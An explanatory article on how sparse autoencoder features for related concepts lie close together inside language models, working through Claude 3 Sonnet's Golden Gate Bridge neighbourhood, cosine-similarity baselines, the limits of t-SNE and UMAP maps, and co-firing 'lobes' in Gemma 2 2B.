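# How features for related concepts cluster in the internal space of language models

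## Features, directions and the distance between them

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers as it works. Researchers can split those lists into components called features, many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as a landmark, a disease or a type of bug in computer code. Features for related concepts tend to lie close together. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found features for other places in San Francisco near a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Nobody had given the model, or the method used to find the features, any labels for which places belong together.

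Two features are "close" when the angle between their directions is small. These directions lie in a space with thousands of dimensions, where everyday intuitions about distance are unreliable. We therefore need a few definitions to state the finding exactly, and a little arithmetic to work out how much closeness to expect by chance.

### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer of the model computes an update and adds it to the list. Engineers call this running total the residual stream, and its contents at a given layer are the token's activation there. According to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025), Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers, so each activation is a point in a space of 2,304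 dimensions.

A feature is a direction in this space that corresponds to a recognisable property of the text. The idea that models store properties this way goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j,$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation for text $x$, $w_j$ is the direction for property $j$, and $\rho_j(x)$ is the degree to which the text has that property. On this picture, the activation for a word in a travel article might be a large amount of a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction plus smaller amounts of "tourism" and "written in English". The hypothesis bundles several assumptions, which Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, list separately: each feature has a single direction, features combine by simple addition, and only a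 few are active at once. None of these holds everywhere. Shi and colleagues point to quantities that vary along curves, and to concepts that take up several dimensions.

A plane has room for two directions at right angles, and a space of 2,304 dimensions has room for 2,304. If a model represents more properties than its space has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. The smallest useful example is three features in a plane, with their directions spread evenly at 120 degrees. If the first feature is active with strength 1 and the others are inactive, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. The two false readings are called interference, and because they are negative, replacing negative numbers with zero removes them. If all three features are equally active, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero, so no method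 can distinguish it from the activation of a text with none of the three properties.

So superposition works well when few features are active together. For directions of length 1, the reading of feature $i$ is

$$\langle w_i, h\rangle = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \langle w_i, w_j\rangle,$$

its true strength $f_i$ plus a contribution from every other active feature, in proportion to the overlap. That contribution is usually an error, although overlap can help when two features are regularly active in the same text.

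### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

Nobody knows a trained model's feature directions in advance, so researchers estimate them from activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a two-layer network that reconstructs each activation from a few features in a very large set. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and the largest SAE had 33,554,432 features.

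The first layer, the encoder, assigns a strength to every feature:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\text{enc}}_{i} \cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right).$$

Here $x$ is the activation. The encoder multiplies each number in $x$ by the matching number in a learned vector for feature $i$, sums the products, adds a learned offset and replaces a negative result with zero (the ReLU). Most features end up at exactly zero. In all three Sonnet autoencoders, the average token had fewer than 300 active features.

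The second layer, the decoder, adds the active features back up:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, W^{\text{dec}}_{i}.$$

Each feature has one decoder vector $W^{\text{dec}}_i$, and it contributes that vector multiplied by its strength. The full set of features is the autoencoder's dictionary. Training adjusts all the vectors and offsets to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

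$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{\text{dec}}_i\rVert.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on every active feature, weighted by $\lambda$. Without the factor $\lVert W^{\text{dec}}_i\rVert$, the length of the decoder vector, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening all the vectors to match.

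The sparsity penalty can produce neighbouring features even though the loss has no term for how decoder vectors relate to each other. Suppose an activation lies at (3, 4) in a plane, and the dictionary has one feature along each axis. Reconstructing the activation takes strengths of 3 and 4, for a total penalty of 7λ. A single feature pointing straight at (3, 4) reconstructs it with strength 5, for a penalty of 5λ. If that combination is common in the data, a dictionary with spare capacity lowers its loss by adding a feature for it, which points between the two old ones.

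The dictionaries are incomplete. Those from Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the features never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, which can point in different directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that, under the linear representation hypothesis, the direction that represents a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction that reads it. Studies of feature geometry therefore have to choose which vectors to compare, and they generally measure distances between decoder vectors because these are what features add to the activation. The same theorem allows two different features to have nearly the same representing direction, so the hypothesis alone does not determine whether neighbouring features are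 related in meaning, and this has to be checked empirically.

### Cosine similarity, and how much of it is chance

The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. The vectors (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2) both have length 3, and their products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so their cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89, which is an angle of about 27 degrees. For (1, 2, 2) and (2, −2, 1), the products add up to 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the vectors are at right angles. A vector's length doesn't affect the result, so (10, 20, 20) has the same cosines with other vectors as (1, 2, 2). A feature's neighbourhood consists of the features with the highest cosine to it.

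Two directions with a cosine of 0.3 are about 73 degrees apart. In a space with thousands of dimensions this is unusually close, because the cosine between two random directions is usually much nearer zero. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives the typical size of this cosine. Given two random directions in $d$ dimensions, we can rotate the space so that the first lies along the first axis. If we write the second as a unit vector, the cosine between them is its first coordinate. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square is $1/d$ on average. The cosine therefore varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. This is 0.051 in 384 dimensions. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions it is 1/48, or about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 is more than 14 standard deviations from zero.

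That comparison slightly understates how close features could be by chance, because a neighbourhood contains the closest features out of thousands, and the closest of thousands of random directions is closer than a typical one. Li and colleagues used a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B. Among 16,000 random directions in the same space, any given direction and its nearest neighbour would have a cosine of about 0.08, and the closest pair overall would reach only about 0.12.

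A dictionary of 16,000 features in 2,304 dimensions has room to keep its features well apart, so if related features have cosines of 0.3 or more, the cause is something other than lack of space. Shi and colleagues give the minimum overlap that superposition requires: for $F$ directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, the squared cosines over all ordered pairs of different directions must add up to at least $F(F-d)/d$. For a dictionary of this size, that minimum works out to a typical cosine of 0.019 per pair, an angle of about 89 degrees. Random directions already come close to this minimum.

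The random baseline assumes that the vectors spread evenly over all the dimensions, but Li and colleagues found that the features in Gemma 2 2B do not. If a set of vectors effectively filled only 100 dimensions, cosine similarities would have a standard deviation of 0.1 by chance, and a similarity of 0.3 would be much less impressive. A careful study therefore also needs a harder baseline than random directions.

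### What a picture of the space keeps

Most people see feature clusters as coloured groups of points on a flat map, nearly always drawn with t-SNE or UMAP. For every point, t-SNE converts distances in the original space into probabilities that other points are its neighbours. It scales the distances separately for each point so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity. It then moves the points around on the plane until the neighbour probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and lays out the resulting network. Both methods are designed to keep near neighbours together and give little weight to longer distances.

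The sizes of clusters on a t-SNE map and the distances between them often mean little, and clusters can appear where the data has none. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) tested the method on artificial data whose true shape was known. Two clusters came out about the same size although one was ten times as spread out as the other. Three clusters often looked equally far apart although one pair was five times as distant as another. At a low perplexity, 500 points of random noise appeared to form clusters.

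Even a clear gap between two groups on a t-SNE map is weak evidence that they are separate in the original data. *t-SNE exaggerates clusters, provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) gives an example with 100 points that t-SNE separates into two distinct groups. The silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and near 0 when there are none, is 0.918 on the map and 0.006 in the original data. The paper explains that this can happen because adding the same constant to every squared distance, or multiplying them all by the same factor, doesn't change the map.

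For feature vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine. If the features in one dictionary have a cosine of 0.9 within a topic and 0 between topics, their squared distances are 0.2 within a topic and 2 between topics. If another dictionary has a cosine of only 0.1 within a topic and still 0 between topics, the squared distances are 1.8 and 2. Dividing the first pair of squared distances by 9 and adding 16/9 gives the second pair, so t-SNE can draw identical maps of the two dictionaries, even though features of the same topic point in nearly the same direction in the first and are nearly orthogonal in the second.

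The maps are still useful. The obvious alternative, principal component analysis (PCA), projects the data onto the plane that preserves the most variance, but with language data that is often very little. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) applied PCA to 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each converted into a vector by a language model. The first two components captured only 6.6% of the variance and the topics blurred together, while t-SNE and UMAP brought out recognisable topics such as video games and mathematics. *Quantifying Local and Global Fidelity of Nonlinear Embeddings* (2026) compared t-SNE with PCA on twelve large datasets. It found that t-SNE preserved near neighbours better on all twelve, while PCA preserved the large-scale layout clearly better on seven. t-SNE did better on both measures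 on one dataset, so its large distances are not always wrong, but a reader cannot tell from the map when to trust them.

De Bodt and colleagues advise treating a two-dimensional map as a source of hypotheses and testing them in the original space. For features, that means checking the cosines between their directions. Li and colleagues did this because they regarded the earlier UMAP plots, in which related features lay close together, as qualitative.

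### In what sense the clustering is unsupervised

Researchers often describe sparse autoencoders as finding features without supervision, which is accurate in the sense that no one specifies which concepts are related. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token of ordinary text. Claude 3 Sonnet was also fine-tuned, which brings in human judgement about good answers but not about which concepts are neighbours. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the model's activations. No one gives it a list of topics, and its loss does not reward placing the Alcatraz feature near the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

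Human choices affect these results, mainly after the features are learned but also before. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected abstract features there, and they set the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. They then presented the neighbourhoods of several features "of interest". People, or another language model, name each feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. A striking neighbourhood in a paper is therefore a selected example with a label added later. Anthropic also published an interactive map where readers can inspect other neighbourhoods. This partly addresses the concern about selection, but browsing the map does not measure how often neighbourhoods group related concepts.

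The human-written training text also contains a lot of information about which concepts are related, even without labels. For example, a guidebook that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is likely to mention Alcatraz a few lines later.

The cases below bear on three questions. The first is whether the clustering is real, meaning that it is stronger than in a fair baseline and does not depend on one dictionary or one attractive picture. The second is what causes it, especially how much comes from words that appear near each other in text. The third is whether the layout reflects a world model, an internal structure that corresponds to the world and that the system uses to produce its output.

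## Claude 3 Sonnet: the features around the Golden Gate Bridge

Anthropic researchers saw this clustering in a much smaller model before they saw it in Claude. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model whose main processing block has 512 neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders of many sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on that block's activations and noticed that the features came in groups.

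One group of features responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters and digits. The dictionary of 512 features had one base64 feature, and the dictionary of 4,096 had three. One of the three fired mainly on letters in such strings, one mainly on digits, and one on strings that decode to ordinary text. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. When they pooled the directions from all three dictionaries and plotted them with UMAP, the base64 features formed a tight cluster, as did the features for Arabic script. They reported small angles between the vectors of similar features.

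The letter feature and the digit feature make nearly the same next tokens more likely, except that the digit feature gives little weight to further digits, because the tokenizer would already have merged two digits in a row into one token. Features that change the output in the same way need similar directions. Bricken and colleagues suspected that this explains the clustering more than the tendency of related features to fire together does.

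To test whether the features merely reflect patterns in the text, the researchers shuffled the numbers inside each of the model's weight matrices and trained a dictionary on the scrambled model. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could not make sense of most of the others, so the trained model had added structure of its own. However, they used this control only to judge whether individual features were interpretable. They did not compare the angles between features in the two models, so the control doesn't settle where the clusters come from.

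### Outward from the bridge

The Sonnet study followed in May 2024, two months after Anthropic released the model. Templeton and colleagues posted the study on arXiv in May 2026 with a new abstract, which lists two remaining limitations: the set of features is incomplete, and there is no rigorous method for evaluating whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

The three dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Their decoder vectors all lie in the same space, so Templeton and colleagues could also look for a feature's neighbours in the other dictionaries.

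The bridge feature, which comes from the largest dictionary, responds to the bridge itself and not just to an English phrase. It fires on photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. In each of several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, it was also the most active feature, on average, on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is close to features for particular places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park at the southern end of the bridge. It is further from features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County, and further still from features for tourist attractions in Europe, such as the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland. Templeton and colleagues concluded that distance between decoder vectors "maps roughly onto relatedness in concept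 space".

The features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature are related to it in different ways. The closest ones could be related by geography, but Solano County is in the San Francisco Bay Area, while Yosemite and Lake Tahoe are on the far side of the state. Skye, which is further out on the list, is in Scotland, and its connection to the bridge is that tourists visit both. Cosine similarity gives one number for each pair of features, and that number doesn't distinguish places that are near each other from places of the same kind.

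Anthropic gave a different selection of neighbours in its summary for the general public, and these are even more varied.

| Neighbour | What it is | What connects it to the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Alcatraz Island | Former prison in the bay | Nearby place, also a tourist attraction |
| Ghirardelli Square | Shops in a former chocolate factory | Nearby place, also a tourist attraction |
| Golden State Warriors | Basketball team | Same city |
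| Gavin Newsom | Governor of California, former mayor of San Francisco | Same city and state |
| 1906 earthquake | Historical event | Same city, 31 years before the bridge opened |
| *Vertigo* | Film by Alfred Hitchcock | Set in the same city, with a scene beside the bridge |

Only the first two of the six are places near the bridge. The others are a basketball team, a politician, an earthquake and a film, which have little in common except San Francisco, so the list is best described as things that come up in writing about the city. We would expect such a list if the layout came largely from which words appear near each other in text. The list includes no other bridge. This proves little, because Anthropic picked the six for a popular article, but nothing in these examples suggests that features are close mainly because they represent the same kind of thing.

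Sonnet does represent the Golden Gate Bridge as a bridge. When Templeton and colleagues looked at the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features were the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for famous landmarks such as Machu Picchu. So the model can represent what kind of thing the bridge is by activating another feature alongside the Golden Gate Bridge feature, whether or not the two features' directions are close. Whether features fire together and whether their directions are close are measured separately, and Li and colleagues later compared the two measurements statistically in Gemma 2 2B.

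### Immunity and inner conflict

Templeton and colleagues described two more neighbourhoods in detail, both around features from the smallest dictionary. The first surrounds an immunology feature and includes a cluster about people with weakened immune systems. On the map, one direction from this cluster leads to particular diseases such as colds and flu, then to immune responses, and then to the organs involved. Another direction leads to microscopic aspects of immunology, such as immunoglobulins (antibodies), and then to techniques such as vaccination.

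A cluster for immunity outside medicine, such as legal immunity, is well apart from all of these. A diplomat's immunity from prosecution has almost nothing to do with antibodies as a topic, but the two share a word and, more abstractly, the idea of protection from something harmful. The example shows that neighbouring features need not share a subject. Either the word or the idea could be the reason the legal features are in this neighbourhood, and the example doesn't show which.

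The gap between medical and legal immunity is plausible, but it comes from a two-dimensional UMAP plot and would need to be checked against the cosine similarities between the features. Joseph Bloom, who works on sparse autoencoders, called for better ways to measure the quality of UMAP plots in a reply to *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* (Burget, 2024).

The other neighbourhood surrounds a feature for inner conflict and doesn't separate cleanly into clusters. A region about balancing trade-offs lies next to one about opposing principles and legal conflict, and both are relatively far from a region about emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt. Anthropic also mentions features for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22".

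This is probably the most interesting of the three cases because a logical inconsistency and a breakup have no obvious text in common, whereas Alcatraz and the Golden Gate Bridge appear together in guidebooks. Both a logical inconsistency and a breakup involve two things in conflict. Word co-occurrence could still produce some of this closeness indirectly, since writers use words like "torn" and "conflict" for both, but nobody measured how much.

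### One San Francisco feature becomes eleven

The Sonnet dictionaries also show feature splitting. A single "San Francisco" feature in the 1-million dictionary corresponds to two features in the 4-million dictionary and eleven narrower ones in the 34-million dictionary. The narrower features lie close to the original and have related meanings.

Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a model has some large set of "true" features, many of them in tight groups, and that a small dictionary represents each group with a single feature. On this view, larger dictionaries gradually split that feature into the group's members, uncovering clusters that already exist in the model.

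The extra features may instead be a by-product of the training method. Because of the sparsity penalty, "San Francisco" plus "tourism" might become a feature of its own, as with the point (3, 4), even if the model only stores the two parts.

On either account, splitting almost automatically produces features that lie close together. If each narrow feature is an equal mixture of a shared San Francisco direction and a direction of its own, and all these directions are at right angles, then each narrow feature has a cosine of about 0.71 with the shared direction, and any two narrow features have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. Eleven such features would form a cluster on a map, but they would all be close because of the one direction they share, so they shouldn't count as eleven separate confirmations that related concepts lie together.

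The splits don't always form a tree. In the one-layer model, features for technical writing split and then merged again as the dictionaries grew. One broad feature fired on the word "the" in mathematical prose. A larger dictionary had a version specific to machine learning, which made the model more likely to predict words like "dataset" and "classifier" next.

Larger dictionaries also contain concepts that smaller ones lack. Near the bridge, the 4-million and 34-million dictionaries have a group of earthquake features. The 1-million dictionary has no such group there, and its nearest features don't seem related to earthquakes. Similarly, in *Llama Scope (2024)*, a set of autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, some features in a wider dictionary were not simply linear combinations of the features in a narrower one.

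Even 34 million features leave many concepts uncovered. Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. To search for a concept, they gave the model a prompt that mentioned it and took the five most active features. They then had Sonnet describe each feature based on the text that activated it, and asked a person whether any description singled out the concept.

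Whether a concept had its own feature depended heavily on how often people write about it. Templeton and colleagues checked chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features that ever fire. The largest dictionary had about 12 million such features, so its threshold was slightly below one mention per 12 million tokens. They estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion such features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

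A neighbourhood therefore contains only the closest concepts that are common enough to have a feature. The absence of an obscure San Francisco landmark is not evidence that the model represents it somewhere else. The model may still have information about the landmark, because several broader features can together identify something. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify.

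### How far three examples go

Templeton and colleagues wrote that looking at nearby features "consistently" turned up related ones, but they chose the three neighbourhoods they described. The paper's list of contributions credits Adam Jermyn with identifying the regions of interest within those neighbourhoods. This is a reasonable way to explore millions of features, but people are good at finding themes in a list once they know which feature it is centred on.

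The paper does not include a blind comparison between features' nearest neighbours and features from elsewhere in the dictionary. In such a test, raters would see both kinds mixed together for each of a set of randomly chosen features, and would judge how related they were to the chosen feature without knowing which were its neighbours.

Its discussion of the neighbourhoods doesn't give the cosines either, and Anthropic has not disclosed how many dimensions Sonnet has, so readers can only roughly estimate the cosine expected by chance. On the forum LessWrong, Aizi (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, estimated that the activations have at most 30,000 dimensions, and a commenter guessed about 8,200. Among 34 million random directions, the closest one to the bridge feature would have a cosine of about 0.03 with 30,000 dimensions and 0.06 with 8,200. The feature's real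 neighbours very likely have higher cosines. *Llama Scope* reports a group of 36 features about threats to humanity whose cosines go no lower than 0.28, while noting that there is no principled threshold for calling two features neighbours. Exceeding the chance level is easy, though, and doesn't show that the closest features are the most related ones.

Aizi questioned how well the features' names fit. The bridge feature is named for its strongest activations, essentially all of which are mentions of the bridge. It activates more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (irrelevant to the name) to 3 (a clean match). Reading their graph by eye, Aizi estimated that the name fits less than 10% of the cases where the feature is active, and that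 the typical case is irrelevant to the bridge. Burget drew a similar conclusion from the same graphs and would trust features only above an activation level of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, which few activations reach.

One reader who replied to Aizi agreed that the strongest examples shouldn't define a feature but argued that counting every activation equally is also misleading. Removing weak activations damages the model's predictions less than removing strong ones, so the reader thought it would be fairer to weight each activation by its strength. Templeton and colleagues had said that setting very weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. The reader conceded that weak activations still matter somewhat and that anyone tracing the model's computation can't ignore them.

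This dispute affects how to interpret a feature's neighbourhood. A feature has the same decoder vector whether it fires strongly or weakly. If the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature actually represents San Francisco landmarks and fires most strongly for the bridge, its closeness to the Alcatraz feature is unsurprising, and part of the distance between the two "concepts" comes from how the features were labelled.

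The causation could also run the other way, with the similarity between two directions causing one feature to activate weakly on text about the other. Suppose the bridge and Alcatraz directions have a cosine of 0.3, and the encoder reads the bridge feature along its decoder direction. A passage that activates Alcatraz with strength 10 then adds 3 to the bridge reading, before the encoder applies its offset. Templeton and colleagues offered this effect, called interference, as one of several explanations for weak activations. They also suggested that the strength might represent the model's confidence, or that the autoencoder had separated the features imperfectly. Their data don't distinguish between these explanations.

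Aizi also compared the paper's lists of safety-related features and found that only 7 of 22 features from the 1-million list had counterparts in the 34-million list. A commenter objected that the lists were probably not exhaustive. Later researchers examined more directly whether neighbourhoods recur in newly trained dictionaries.

### Turning the bridge feature up

The most famous result about the bridge feature came from steering, which means changing a feature's strength. At every token, Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error. They fixed the bridge feature in the reconstruction at ten times its highest recorded value, then added the error back and let the model continue. When asked about its physical form, the altered model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

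Anthropic put this version online for 24 hours as "Golden Gate Claude". It recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10. It responded to a request for a love story with one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature gives good evidence that it affects what the model writes, and that its name fits at high strength. The experiment doesn't show how nearby features are related, because the researchers changed only one feature and didn't compare the result with changes to the Alcatraz feature or a distant one. They could have amplified many features one at a time and checked whether close pairs change the output in more similar ways than distant pairs. The explanation from the one-layer model, that features lie close together because they have similar effects on the output, predicts that close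 pairs would.

The demonstration may also have affected neighbouring features. If the Alcatraz direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the bridge direction, adding a large amount of the bridge direction also adds 0.3 times that amount along the Alcatraz direction. Templeton and colleagues also noted that steering usually required values outside a feature's normal range. They suspected this was because they were changing only one feature, whereas in ordinary text several related features would be active with it.

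### Closeness and analogy

In its public summary, Anthropic also suggested that this organisation of concepts "might be the origin" of Claude's ability to make analogies and metaphors. It presented no experiment to support this, and nobody appears to have tested the idea on Claude's features since. Two studies of other models come close to testing it.

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, studied when a model transfers a property from one thing to another. For example, a model that learns that two animals have feathers and that the second is a bird might infer that the first is a bird too. They proved that a very simplified transformer makes this inference when it trains on all these facts together. Training on the shared property gives the two animals nearly the same internal direction, with a cosine approaching 1, so whatever the model then learns about one also applies to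 the other. If the model first learns that the second animal is a bird and only later that both animals have feathers, it can fit all the facts and still fail to make the inference. Experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters broadly agreed with the theory.

Closeness between two feature directions can support one simple kind of analogy, at least when the directions almost coincide. The directions for the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz can't be that close, or the model would confuse the two places.

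Solving analogies between pairs takes more than information about the individual items. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, gave three open models problems such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", and kept only those for which the model could already recall both facts. They decoded the models' internal states and found information about the individual books and people whether the model answered correctly or not. They found much less information about the relation, "author of", when it answered wrongly. Some failures came later, when the model had to apply the relation to the second pair. Altering the internal state to help with this step corrected up to 38.1% of the wrong answers that remained after a first intervention.

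The closeness of two features doesn't show how their concepts are related. To complete "the Golden Gate Bridge is to San Francisco as Tower Bridge is to", a model must apply the relation "located in" to Tower Bridge to get London. That relation can't be read from the closeness of the Golden Gate Bridge feature to the features for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors and *Vertigo*.

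## Gemma 2 2B: do features that fire together lie together?

Li and colleagues at MIT recorded which features of Gemma 2 2B are active in the same stretches of text, grouped the features on that basis alone, and then checked whether the features in each group also point in similar directions. This gave them a numerical test, whereas people had picked the Golden Gate Bridge and the other earlier examples and judged their neighbourhoods by eye. The work appeared in October 2024, and a revised version followed in the journal *Entropy* in March 2025.

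How often two features fire together is only a rough measure of how related their meanings are, but a computer can count it for all 128 million pairs in a dictionary of 16,000 features without anyone naming the features first.

Features that fire together don't have to have similar decoder vectors, and features with similar vectors don't have to fire together. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that an autoencoder can reconstruct its data perfectly with two features that have identical decoder vectors and never fire together, or with two that always fire together and have vectors at right angles. The first case could arise through feature splitting. If a dictionary splits one feature by context, so that one copy fires in legal text and the other everywhere else, both copies can keep the original direction.

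*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports something similar in real dictionaries, some of which have between 10 and 100 features whose nearest neighbour has a cosine above 0.97. In the dictionary that the researchers checked, all of those neighbours were dead, meaning that they did not fire once in more than 250 million tokens, so the features in each pair never fired together despite having almost the same direction.

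### Counting shared blocks of text

The dictionary comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. It covers layer 12, near the middle of the model, and an average of 41 features are active on each token. Li and colleagues ran the model on 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large public collection of text that includes computer code, scientific papers, chat logs and parliamentary proceedings. They used up to 1,024 tokens of each document, split into blocks of 256, for at most 200,000 blocks. They counted a feature as firing if its strength was above 1, and two features as co-firing if both fired somewhere in the same block.

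A block of 256 tokens is a paragraph or two, so two features can fire in the same block without ever firing on the same token. In Anthropic's one-layer model, one base64 feature fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. A token-by-token count would show that these two rarely fire together, while a long base64 string would put both in the same block. But counting by block also links features that share only the kind of document they occur in.

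The number of shared blocks is not a good measure by itself, because a feature that fires nearly everywhere shares blocks with everything. The phi coefficient corrects for this:

$$\phi = \frac{N\, n_{AB} - n_A\, n_B}{\sqrt{n_A (N - n_A)\; n_B (N - n_B)}}.$$

Here $N$ is the total number of blocks, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of blocks in which features A and B fire, and $n_{AB}$ is the number in which both fire. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables. It is 1 if the features fire in exactly the same blocks, 0 if their firing is unrelated, and negative if they fire together less often than expected by chance.

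Suppose feature A fires in 100 of 1,000 blocks, feature B in 80, and both in 40. The numerator is 1,000 × 40 − 100 × 80 = 32,000. The denominator is the square root of 100 × 900 × 80 × 920, or about 81,400, so phi is about 0.39. If A and B were unrelated, both would fire in about 8 blocks, and phi would be 0.

Li and colleagues also tried four other measures, which give quite different values for the same counts.

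| Measure | How to compute it | A and B share 40 blocks | A and B unrelated (8 blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | Formula above | 0.39 | 0 |
| Jaccard | Blocks with both, divided by blocks with at least one | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Dice | Twice the blocks with both, divided by A's blocks plus B's blocks | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Overlap | Blocks with both, divided by the blocks of the rarer feature | 0.50 | 0.10 |
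| Simple matching | Blocks with both or neither, divided by all blocks | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Simple matching barely distinguishes the two cases, because most features are inactive in most blocks and it counts blocks where neither feature fires as agreement. Jaccard and Dice ignore those blocks but give higher scores to features that fire often. For example, two unrelated features that each fire in 900 of 1,000 blocks would have a Jaccard score of 0.82 and a phi of 0. Overlap is high whenever a rare feature fires only where a common one does, so a feature for one San Francisco landmark could score 1 with a feature that fires on nearly all English text.

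### From pairs to lobes

The next step uses spectral clustering to group the features by their co-firing scores. The features are treated as points in a network, and the link between each pair is as strong as their co-firing score. The method aims to split the network into a chosen number of groups by cutting weak links and keeping strong ones. If six features form two triangles with strong links inside each and one weak link between them, the best split into two groups cuts the weak link.

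There are too many ways to divide 16,000 features to check them all, so the method uses the link strengths to calculate a few new coordinates for each feature, with strongly linked features getting similar coordinates. A standard algorithm such as k-means then groups the features by these coordinates. The method does not use the decoder vectors, and it always returns the number of groups the researcher requests, whether or not the data has that many natural groups.

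Li and colleagues named the groups "lobes" after those in the brain, where neurons with related functions tend to lie near each other. They describe the comparison as playful.

To see what the lobes respond to, the researchers ran 10,000 documents through the model and recorded which lobe had the largest share of its features firing on each block of text. With two lobes, each containing roughly half the features, one dominated on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the English lobe mainly split into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat and parliamentary debates, and one for long scientific papers. All five co-firing measures produced a lobe for code and mathematics.

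### A huge deviation from chance and a modest match

Li and colleagues tested in two ways whether the lobes match the features' positions. First, they ran spectral clustering again, this time using the cosines between decoder vectors, and compared the resulting clusters with the lobes using adjusted mutual information. Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature's label in one grouping reduces the uncertainty about its label in the other. The adjustment subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so a score of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means identical groupings.

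The second test used logistic regression, a simple classifier that separates groups with flat boundaries. It was trained on the positions and lobes of 80% of the features, then predicted the lobes of the remaining 20% from their positions. The score was balanced accuracy, the proportion of correct answers in each lobe, averaged so that every lobe counts equally regardless of size.

Phi gave the best match on both tests. To compare these results with chance, the researchers shuffled the cluster labels in the first test and replaced the decoder vectors with random directions in the second. The real scores were 954 and 74 standard deviations above these baselines.

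These numbers rule out luck, but they measure how sure we can be that some match exists, not how close it is. Li and colleagues report the scores themselves only in graphs. In the graph for the shuffling test, the axis runs from 0 to about 0.06, so the real adjusted mutual information can't be much higher than that.

A rough calculation gives the same figure. If both groupings split 16,000 features into two equal halves, shuffling produces scores with a standard deviation of about √2 / (2 × 16,000 × ln 2), or 0.00006, and 954 times this is 0.06. For equal halves, a score of 0.06 means that about 64% of the features are on matching sides, compared with 50% by chance. The same agreement in a dictionary of 160 features would be only about 9 standard deviations from chance, so the figure of 954 is due in large part to the size of the dictionary. Using more clusters doesn't produce close agreement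 either, since the axis of the graph for different numbers of clusters goes up to only about 0.2.

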